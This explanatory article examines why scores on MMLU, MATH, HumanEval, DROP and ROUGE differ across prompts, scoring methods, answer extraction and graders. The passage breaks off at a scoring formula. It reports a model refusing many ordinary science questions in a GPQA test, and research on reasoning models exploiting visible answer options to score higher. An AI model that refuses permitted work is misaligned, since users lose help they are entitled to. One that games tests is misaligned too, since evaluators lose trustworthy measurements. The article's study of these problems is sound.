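# Why language-model benchmark scores are hard to compare: MMLU, MATH, HumanEval, DROP and ROUGE

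## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a method for scoring the answers. Developers, buyers and reporters use benchmark scores to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But Meta's LLaMA-65B has scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The model and the questions were the same both times, but different software presented the questions and scored the answers. Both scores appear in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

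Both figures are arithmetically correct. A benchmark score is the result of a series of steps, each involving a choice that another team could reasonably make differently.

### From one question to a published number

One MMLU item is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. Its four options include hexokinase and protein transporters called GLUT4, and the answer key marks GLUT4, option A, as correct. An evaluation harness is software that sends test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. It first turns the item into a prompt, the text that the model receives. In the paper that introduced MMLU, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) began each prompt with a line naming the subject, then gave the question and its options, and ended with the word "Answer:".

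They also put solved examples before the question. This is called few-shot prompting, and a "5-shot" prompt contains five examples. Early models had learned only to continue text. Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, that such a model needs a pattern to continue and does poorly when given only a question. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored about 37.7% on MMLU without examples and 43.9% with them. Models trained to follow instructions no longer need examples, and Lambert dates the general move away from them to early 2025. MMLU scores from 2021 and 2026 may therefore be based on quite different prompts.

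The model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Suppose the correct answer is A and, with invented figures, the model gives 40% to the token "The" after "Answer:", 30% to "A", 20% to "B" and 5% each to "C" and "D". One kind of harness uses log-likelihood scoring, which compares only the probabilities of the four letters. It marks the item as correct because "A" has the highest of the four, and the model generates no text. Another kind of harness has the model generate an answer by repeatedly picking a next token and adding it to the prompt. Here the answer would probably begin with "The", and whether it is marked correct depends on what follows.

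A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which token the software picks. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of picking the top token approaches 100%. At any higher setting, the same model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Evaluators can't simply set the temperature to 0 because, as Lambert notes, models that reason at length before answering need a temperature above 0 to reach their best scores.

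If the model writes out a response, the harness must find the final answer in it, a step called answer extraction. For Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, Lambert's team used an MMLU prompt that told the model to reason briefly and then end with a fixed phrase containing the answer's letter in parentheses. A program then searched for that phrase. If a model had worked out the glucose question correctly but ended with "so it must be GLUT4", a strict program would not have found an answer.

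The harness then applies the item's scoring rule. MMLU gives 1 for the right letter and 0 for anything else. The harness averages these scores over all the items. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, so the glucose question moves the average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems, so each one counts for 0.6 percentage points.

Finally, the developer decides which score to publish. Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they compute before answering, and each setting produces its own score. OpenAI states in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for a September 2026 model, that the scores shown are the maximum at any effort setting. That choice is defensible, but it means the scores aren't directly comparable with another company's scores at a default setting.

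### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The metric is the rule that turns answers into a number. MMLU uses accuracy, which is the share of items the model got right. Accuracy works well when answers are either right or wrong, but badly when they can be partly right.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is a list of five countries, and a model names four countries, three of which are on the list. Precision is the share of what the model gave that is correct, here 3/4 or 75%. Recall is the share of the correct answer that the model managed to give, here 3/5 or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

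F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The ordinary mean would be 0.675, so the choice of mean hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when precision and recall are far apart. If a model names 100 countries, including all five correct ones, its recall is 100% and its precision is 5%. The ordinary mean is then 52.5%, while F1 is 9.5%.

A stricter metric, exact match, gives 1 if the answer equals the reference after light clean-up and 0 otherwise, so both models in the example get 0. Averaging can also hide differences between models. A model can average an F1 of 67% over a whole benchmark by getting two thirds of the questions entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, or without ever giving a complete answer.

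### Four benchmarks and a metric

On MMLU, the model answers each question with one letter. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) uses problems from high-school mathematics competitions without the answer options, so the model must produce the answer itself and put it in a marked box. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, where the model writes a short Python function and software runs it against an average of 7.7 tests per problem. For *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a reading comprehension benchmark, crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages that require adding, counting or sorting to answer.

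Unlike the other four, ROUGE is a metric with no questions of its own, although people often mention them together. It measures how many words or word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Researchers apply it to many datasets, most of them collections of summaries, so a ROUGE score means little to a reader who does not know which dataset it comes from.

| | What it tests | What the model must produce | Metric | Number of items | What 50% would mean |
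|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge and problem solving in 57 subjects | A choice among four options | Accuracy | 14,079 test questions | Half the questions right; guessing gives 25% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | A final answer in a box | Accuracy, by exact match after clean-up | 5,000 test problems | Half the final answers right |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions from a description | Code that runs | pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests | 164 problems | For k = 1: a single attempt succeeds half the time, averaged over the problems |
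| DROP | Reading a passage and calculating with its contents | A number, a date or words from the text | Exact match and F1 | 9,622 test questions | For F1: half credit on average, perhaps with no answer fully right |
| ROUGE (metric only) | Overlap with a reference text | Any text, often a summary | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and other variants | None of its own | For ROUGE-1 recall: half the reference's words also occur in the text |

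An 80% in one row therefore isn't comparable to an 80% in another, as the human scores show. On MMLU, 80% is about ten points below the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts, and far above the 34.5% that crowd workers achieved. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. The students scored between 40% and 90%, and a score of 80% would have beaten four of them. With only six people and 20 problems, this is a rough comparison, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. On DROP, the expert level is an F1 of 96.4%, so a system at 80% is about 16 points below it.

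A good ROUGE score can be much lower. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026) presents a system for writing survey papers automatically and compares it with a rival system. The new system's texts scored 0.448 on ROUGE-1 recall, which counts single words, but the same texts scored only 0.125 on ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words. Both scores beat the rival's, which were 0.419 and 0.115.

### Where the five stand in late 2026

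The four benchmarks were hard for models at first. The best system Dua and colleagues built for DROP in 2019 reached an F1 of 47.0%. Chen and colleagues made HumanEval to test OpenAI's Codex, which solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt in 2021. The best model on MATH that year scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend held, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical.

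The trend did not hold. By October 2023, a system built on GPT-4 had solved 90.2% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt (*L2MAC*, 2023). That system included a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and lets it act in several steps. Codex worked without one, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. For MATH, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994.

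A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate good models from better ones. The ceiling is usually below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes; Lambert puts it at 90% to 95% for most tests. His team's 2024 evaluation suite for Tülu 3 included MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and DROP, and he says later reasoning models saturated the suites of that period.

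The release pages of at least one large company support his claim. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra have about forty rows, and none of the five benchmarks appears in them. GPQA Diamond, a successor to these tests made up of graduate-level science questions, is also becoming less useful for telling models apart. The tables give scores for six models, all between 92.6% and 96.0%. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic already considered the test saturated in June 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, OpenAI pointed to tests such as Agents' Last Exam, which consists of multistep professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

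Developers of open models still run some of the older tests during training. While building Olmo 3, a 2025 model, Lambert's team measured how much MMLU and MATH scores vary between runs. ROUGE scores were still deciding comparisons in July 2026. Newer benchmarks also use the older tests' metrics. HumanEval made it standard to distinguish success in a single attempt from success within several, and OpenAI reports both for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering: 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

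Newer tests often do not share a unit. METR, an independent evaluator, publishes a time horizon, which is the number of hours human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Remote Labor Index is the share of freelance projects that an AI system does at least as well as a professional. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 1318 points for building interactive 3D scenes, based on human graders' judgements. OpenAI's tables include percentages for which lower is better.

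### Two problems that look alike

The first of two problems is that different benchmarks use different metrics. This problem is at least visible, since a reader who knows that DROP uses F1 and MMLU uses accuracy can see that their scores aren't directly comparable. The remedy is to know what each metric measures.

The second problem is harder to notice, because one name can cover several calculations. Both LLaMA-65B figures were "accuracy on MMLU". Reuel and colleagues traced the GPT-5 claim to its origin and found that "MATH" meant MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. ROUGE scores can differ because of a single default setting. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing about citations, re-ran older systems with a different ROUGE package, and scores rose by about 3 points. One package reduced words to their stems before counting matches and the other did not, but scores from both are called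 "ROUGE-1".

This second problem persists with better models. In 2026 the testing company Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. The model's safeguards made it refuse many of the science questions, so Vals AI had to decide how to score refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports an accuracy of 55.56% when refusals counted as failures and 93.18% when the refused questions were passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The gap is more than twice as wide as the one for LLaMA-65B, and the higher figure measures the two models together.

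## MMLU: accuracy on multiple-choice questions

MMLU gives one point for the right letter and nothing for a wrong one, but the difficulty is in deciding which letter the model chose.

Hendrycks and colleagues had students collect MMLU's questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test questions each. An overall score can hide very uneven results across subjects. The largest GPT-3 model got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

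### Three ways to score one question

In the glucose example, the correct answer was A, and the invented probabilities were 40% for the token "The", 30% for "A", 20% for "B" and 5% each for "C" and "D".

The original code by Hendrycks and colleagues uses log-likelihood scoring on the four letters, so the model gets the point.

HELM, an evaluation harness from Stanford University, requires the model to generate the right letter. In this example, the most probable token is "The", so the model scores zero on the question.

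The January 2023 version of lm-evaluation-harness, which the non-profit lab EleutherAI maintains, compares the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. via hexokinase". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated with the prompt and the earlier tokens in view. Software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small to store accurately:

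log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ | prompt, token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The table continues the example with more invented figures.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text after the letter | Probability of the whole answer | Tokens, with the letter | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (GLUT4, correct) | 30% | 2% | 0.60% | 12 | 65% |
| B (insulin) | 20% | 2% | 0.40% | 8 | 50% |
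| C (hexokinase) | 5% | 20% | 1.00% | 6 | 46% |
| D (acid transporters) | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 9 | 43% |

Option C now scores highest, so the model gets the question wrong. C scores higher than A because it is shorter. The tokens after "A" and "C" each have a probability of roughly 70%, but there are eleven after "A" and only five after "C", and each extra token makes the product smaller.

Length normalization is meant to correct this. The simplest version divides the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens, which is equivalent to comparing the geometric means in the last column. A then wins again. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that, under this version, two models can give every text the same probability and still get different scores because they split the text into tokens differently. The harness therefore divides by the number of bytes, which for English text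 is about the number of characters, and reports this score next to the raw one. A wins by that method too, since its answer has 41 bytes and C's has 18.

Another correction subtracts the answer's log-probability when the model isn't shown the question, so that an answer gets no credit for being a common phrase. OpenAI used this correction for GPT-3 on a few benchmarks. According to EleutherAI, the only justification OpenAI gave for choosing those benchmarks was that the correction improved the results.

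### Eight models, scored three ways

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores there were far below those in Meta's paper. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the original MMLU code. Hugging Face ran both, along with HELM, on the same eight models.

| Model | HELM (generated letter) | Harness, January 2023 (whole answers) | Original code (letter probabilities) |
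|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1% | 37.7% | 47.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9% | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| RedPajama-7B | 27.5% | 34.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |

No fixed correction could convert MMLU scores from one implementation to another, because the differences vary by model. LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by 6.6 points in HELM and by 7.8 in the original code, but trails it by 3.9 in the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B, the weakest model in HELM, scores almost 8 points higher in the harness than in HELM, while LLaMA-65B scores 15 points lower. The scores span 38 points in HELM and only 19 in the harness.

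A weak model can do better on whole answers because it may recognize the right answer but fail to connect it to a letter. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked at what GPT-NeoX-20B wrote and concluded that it was failing to follow the letter format. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model got 72.4% when the software compared the probabilities of the answer texts and the prompt listed no options. It got 26.5%, about the level of guessing, when it had to pick a letter.

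Hugging Face's comparison doesn't isolate the scoring method, though, because the prompts also differed slightly. The original prompt starts with a line naming the subject, followed by the question and the options. HELM keeps that line, with an extra space, and puts "Question:" before the question. The harness drops the subject line and adds "Question:" before the question and "Choices:" before the options. All three used the same five solved examples, but not necessarily in the same order.

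A bug may also have lowered LLaMA's scores. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, a user blamed the way the harness split text into tokens. The user estimated that a later version of the harness would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average, and said LLaMA-65B would reach 63.7%. Around the same time, volunteers rewrote the harness's MMLU scoring to match the original code, so it is unclear how much of LLaMA-65B's 15-point loss came from the scoring method and how much from the possible bug.

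Biderman and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They kept the prompt the same, gave no solved examples, and changed only whether the software compared letters or answer texts. Their answer texts left out the letter, which Hugging Face says the old harness included. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% with letters and 48.3% with texts, while Falcon-7B did better with texts, scoring 29.1% compared with 25.4% for letters. So the pattern in Hugging Face's table is real, although the effects may be smaller than the table suggests.

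Two teams that both compare letter probabilities can still get different rankings, because the space after "Answer:" can be a separate token or part of the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on MMLU both ways. With a separate space, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first with 82.3%, ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B with 81.9%. With the space attached to the letter, Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%. All 15 models scored higher with the space attached, most by less than 2 points, so evaluators could at least agree on one method.

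### What Stanford found in published scores

Hugging Face's leaderboard soon switched to the corrected harness, but developers went on publishing scores from their own software. Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gave several reasons these scores were hard to compare. Some developers used unusual prompting methods that raised their own model's score, as Google did when it compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. Many papers described their prompts too vaguely for anyone to recreate them, and most developers didn't report using open evaluation software. The scores in the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 papers came from internal versions of the models that outsiders could not test. When outsiders tested a released model, they sometimes got a lower score than its developer had reported. One group measured 65.2% for a model that scored 71.8% in Google's Gemini paper, both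 with five examples in the prompt.

Mai and Liang reran 25 models on every test question in all 57 subjects. Earlier HELM leaderboards had used only five subjects. Every model got the same five examples per subject and had to generate the letter of its answer. The prompts were identical except for Claude models. Mai and Liang published every prompt and response.

Most of HELM's MMLU results were within 2 percentage points of the developer's figure, but some were up to 5 points away, which was enough to change the order of the models. Anthropic had reported 78.5% for Claude 2.1, and Mistral had reported 77.6% for Mixtral 8x22B. In HELM, Claude 2.1 got 73.5% and Mixtral 8x22B got 77.8%.

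All eight models available only through their developers' services scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored slightly higher in HELM. Developers of closed models may have chosen more flattering conditions, but HELM's conditions may also have suited those models badly. A uniform prompt is easy to check, but it doesn't necessarily suit every model equally well. Claude 3 answered the standard prompt in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to reply with a single letter. Claude 2 accepted only prompts in Anthropic's own dialogue format.

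### Is one method right?

Hugging Face considered choosing the method that gave the highest average score, because it would bring out the most ability. It said this was the original code's letter comparison, although HELM's method has a slightly higher average over the eight models (42.6% against 42.3%). It objected that the letter comparison restricts the model to four possible answers and so may help weak models too much.

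Hugging Face's table gives little support to that worry. HELM, which lets the model generate any token, gives scores within 2.4 points of the original code's for all eight models, and Falcon-7B did better in HELM. The differences are probably small because the five solved examples show even a weak model that a letter should come next.

The two methods can give very different scores when chat models are tested without examples. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored four chat models on MMLU both by the probability of the first token and by the answer that the model wrote out. Gemma-7B got 30.2% by the first method and 50.8% by the second. Llama-2-7B went from 34.9% to 43.1%, while Mistral-7B hardly changed. Chat models often begin with a word like "Sure", and the most probable letter at that point may not be the one they eventually give. Xinpeng Wang, Bolei Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer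 is C*, found that the two methods gave different answers in more than 60% of cases for some models.

Scoring generated answers is closer to real use, but it also tests whether the model follows the format. Biderman and colleagues consider log-likelihood scoring better suited to small models and to base models, which have not learned to follow instructions. It also involves no sampling, so chance does not affect the score.

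Evaluators often have to use generated answers because many commercial interfaces do not reveal token probabilities. Mai and Liang had models generate their answers for this reason. The same limitation can lead evaluators to use two methods in one comparison. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a test of advanced mathematics, used log-likelihood scoring for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones, so part of any gap between the two groups may come from the scoring.

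It makes sense to use letter probabilities when tracking a base model during training and generated answers when testing a product that people will talk to. A single ranking should not mix scores from the two methods.

### Models that reason before they answer

The 2023 methods assume that the answer comes immediately after the prompt. Most current models write out their reasoning first (a chain of thought), so the next token after "Answer:" may only be the start of that reasoning. Lambert says that generated answers have been standard since about 2024 for models that have been through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Log-likelihood scoring remains standard for models that have only completed the earlier stage, pretraining.

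At first it wasn't clear that reasoning helped on MMLU. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that accuracy was almost the same with and without reasoning, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Most MMLU questions test whether the model knows a fact, and reasoning doesn't help much if the model doesn't know it.

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with about 12,000 questions and up to ten options each. Yubo Wang, Xueguang Ma and colleagues (*MMLU-Pro*, 2024) built it by removing the MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly and adding questions that require calculation. They then tested several models with and without reasoning.

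| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

On MMLU, reasoning made little difference to the strongest models and lowered the scores of the two smallest by almost 4 points. On MMLU-Pro, it raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points. GPT-4o beats GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU-Pro whether both models reason or both answer directly, but comparing GPT-4o's direct answers with GPT-4 Turbo's reasoned ones would put GPT-4 Turbo ahead by 10 points.

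The effect of reasoning on MMLU scores isn't always small. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from about 66% with five examples to about 70% with reasoning. With reasoning, the placement of the space before the answer letter no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, because the reasoning had usually already determined the letter.

When a model reasons before answering, its final answer again has to be found in the text. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran five reasoning models on MMLU and applied five rules for extracting the final letter, one of which also needed an extra instruction in the prompt. With a strict rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is X", Qwen3-8B came first, ahead of the larger Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B. With a version that accepted more phrasings, Qwen3-14B came first and Qwen3-8B fell to third. Some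 responses gave the text of an option instead of its letter, and others put the answer in mathematical formatting that the rules did not cover.

Their remedy is to give the model its own reasoning followed by "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the answer letters. This applies Hendrycks and colleagues' 2020 method after the model has reasoned. With this method, the three Qwen3 models' scores rose with model size. The largest model gained the most, going from 82.1% with its best extraction rule to 87.1%. However, the method requires a second call to the model, and the new answer sometimes contradicts the one in the reasoning. For closed models whose probabilities aren't available, the evaluator would still have to read a letter from generated text.

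Evaluators also disagree about what to do when extraction fails. Jo and colleagues count the response as wrong. For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues try two search patterns and, if both fail, pick an option at random. With ten options, random picks would add about 1 percentage point to the score of a model with 10% unreadable responses.

These choices are still not standardized in 2026. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) used an MMLU variant with written reasoning and added its own strict and flexible rules for extracting answers. It also used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the questions. According to the *Language Model Evaluation Harness* release notes, since July 2025 the harness has been able to remove the reasoning before it scores the answer, so that an option rejected in the reasoning is not scored as the final answer.

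Reasoning can also change what a multiple-choice test measures, because a model that sees the options while it reasons can eliminate implausible ones or work backwards from them. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with and without options. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options, guessing among four options on the other 40% would add 10 points, for a total of 70%. If it actually scores 80% with options, Raman and colleagues call the extra 10 points exploitation. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than they did without options. When models saw the options only after reasoning, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance without options.

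This effect depends on the model and the task. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models only the answer options from a legal test, without the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 52.4% right, but DeepSeek R1, which also reasons at length, got 23.1%, no better than chance. On a test about what characters in a story believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models did substantially better without the options. When they could see the options, they had often looked for reasons to justify one of them instead of working through the story.

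Old and new MMLU scores can therefore be compared only when the difference is large. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, based on letter probabilities after five examples, while GPT-4o scored 88.7% in 2024 using written reasoning. In the tests above, adding reasoning moved MMLU scores by about 4 points in either direction, so most of that 45-point rise must come from better models. But a 2-point gap between a 2023 score and a 2026 score could come entirely from the change of method. The two models can't always be rerun under the old conditions, because some new models cannot answer without reasoning. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that GPT-5.6 has no setting that turns reasoning off. The old models can be rerun with reasoning if they are still available, but this would put some of them at a disadvantage, as it did Llama-3-8B.

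## MATH: judging whether two answers are equal

Because MATH has no answer options, a model can give the right answer in a form nobody anticipated. The 5,000 test problems and 7,500 training problems come from competitions such as the AMC 10 and the AIME. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each problem has a worked solution in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, with the final answer inside a `\boxed{}` command.

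Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to score by exact match, so they gave the reference answers a strict format. For example, probabilities are simplified fractions, and polynomials begin with the highest power. Their code also ignored spaces, made units optional and treated 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. They expected these rules to cover nearly all the ways two equal answers could differ. That was reasonable for models that had trained on MATH's own problems and learned its conventions. Later models wrote answers in much more varied ways, which the program that decides whether an answer is right, here called a grader, had to handle.

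### Extract, parse, compare

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes the grader used for Minerva, a Google model. The grader extracted the final answer from the model's text, used an algebra program called SymPy to parse it into a mathematical object, and compared that object with the reference answer. A common way to compare two expressions is to subtract one from the other and simplify. For example, 1/√3 and √3/3 are different strings, but 1/√3 − √3/3 simplifies to zero, so the answers are equal.

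Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used a similar grader until early 2025. The company's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at every step of the grading.

- Extraction: the grader looked for a fixed sentence, taken from the Minerva paper, that began "Final answer is" and ended "I hope it is correct". A model that closed its solution by saying that the sum of a series was 7/9 got nothing, because it had not used the sentence.
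- Parsing: one answer was (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞), meaning every number below −14 or above −3. The parser could not read intervals and returned nothing. It read another answer, the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, as just 0.
- Comparison: the grader treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, since subtracting them leaves 1/3,000,000.

Even a perfect grader of this kind checks only the final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues read Minerva's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that 8% of those with a correct final answer had wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level.

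### Should 0.333333 count as 1/3?

The first two failures are clearly mistakes by the grader, but the third is debatable. 0.333333 is not equal to 1/3, and a competition that requires an exact value would expect the fraction. But a model that writes 0.333333 has almost certainly found the right value, and the decimal is good enough for most practical purposes. Math-Verify, a grader Hugging Face released in January 2025, accepts it.

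A lenient grader can accept wrong answers. One way to accept rounded answers is to use a relative tolerance, which ignores any difference below a certain fraction of the reference answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a grader with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. It would therefore accept 10,001 for 10,000, although being off by one is a common mistake in counting problems. A tighter tolerance only raises the threshold. The decimal 0.333333 differs from 1/3 by one part in a million, so any relative tolerance that accepts it will also accept 1,000,001 for 1,000,000.

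Rounding both numbers to six decimal places avoids that problem, but then any two numbers smaller than half a millionth count as equal. Math-Verify passed Xin's off-by-one test at every size, so a grader can accept 0.333333 without making that mistake. Somebody still has to decide how much rounding to allow, and that decision is rarely published with the score.

### The regrading of February 2025

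Hugging Face noticed the problem because Alibaba's Qwen models scored far lower on the leaderboard than in Alibaba's own reports. It replaced the old grader with Math-Verify by changing three lines of code, then re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. The test consisted of the 1,324 level 5 problems in MATH's test set, which are the hardest.

With the new grader, the average model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points. Algebra scores rose by 8.27 points, probably because algebra answers are often sets or matrices, which the old grader handled badly. The main effect was that some models gained far more than others. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models first and Qwen derivatives in most of the places below them. On the overall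 leaderboard, which also included other benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

The old grader lowered some model families' scores more than others' because they had been trained to use a different answer format. DeepSeek models usually put the answer in `\boxed{}`, which was MATH's original format, but the old grader could not extract it from there. Many developers train models on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that a grader rewards. If that grader requires a box, the model learns to write one, and five examples with a different ending may not be enough to change that. The models with the most mathematical training may therefore have lost the most points.

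Suppose one model solves 60% of the problems but uses the required sentence in only 40% of those solutions, while another solves 35% and always uses it. The old grader would give the first model 24% and the second 35%.

There is less reason to count a formatting failure as a real weakness in a model when the prompt shows the requested format only in examples. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, which documents the research group's own test on the same 1,324 problems, describes a clearer approach. The model is told twice that its last line must begin with "ANSWER:" and told that no box is necessary. A model that ignores this explicit instruction gets no points.

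### How often graders are wrong

Most research on grader errors concerns reinforcement learning, because a model trained with a bad grader learns from incorrect feedback. The same programs score benchmarks, so the results apply here too. A grader's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected two model responses to each of 4,000 problems, 1,000 from each of four mathematics datasets, including MATH. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 responses as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three popular rule-based graders, including Math-Verify, had a precision above 99% but an average recall of only 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven.

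Recall was also lower for stronger models, which shrinks the gap between their scores and those of weaker models. For example, if a model solves 90% of problems and the grader accepts 86% of its correct answers, it scores 77%. A weaker model that solves 80% of problems scores 76% if its answers are simpler and the grader accepts 95% of the correct ones.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger error rate in *TinyV*. They had a small DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. Two language models then judged these answers again and agreed that 38.5% were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation,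 such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% and Huang and colleagues' 14% are closer than they look, because the first is a share of rejected answers and the second is a share of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and the grader rejects 14% of the correct ones, or 112. If it makes no other mistakes, it also rejects all 200 wrong answers, so about 36% of the 312 rejected answers are correct.

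Xin's audit rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so it needed no model to label anything. It then tested four grader configurations on the rewrites. Math-Verify accepted 53.8% of them, the lowest share, with a setting that reads plain expressions, and 79.9% with its default setting. The two settings gave different verdicts on half of the pairs, so "graded with Math-Verify" is an incomplete description of a method. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures at the default setting, so many of them should be easy to fix. An older program that only cleans up text accepted the highest share, 95.2%, but this doesn't make it the better grader for real answers, since nobody knows how often models write the forms that Xin tested.

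The alternative is to ask a language model whether two answers match. Such a grader can see that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same without a rule for units. It can also be wrong in the other direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and reported error rates for both kinds of grader on MATH problems. A rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The measured score follows from these rates:

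measured score = true accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers rejected) + (1 − true accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

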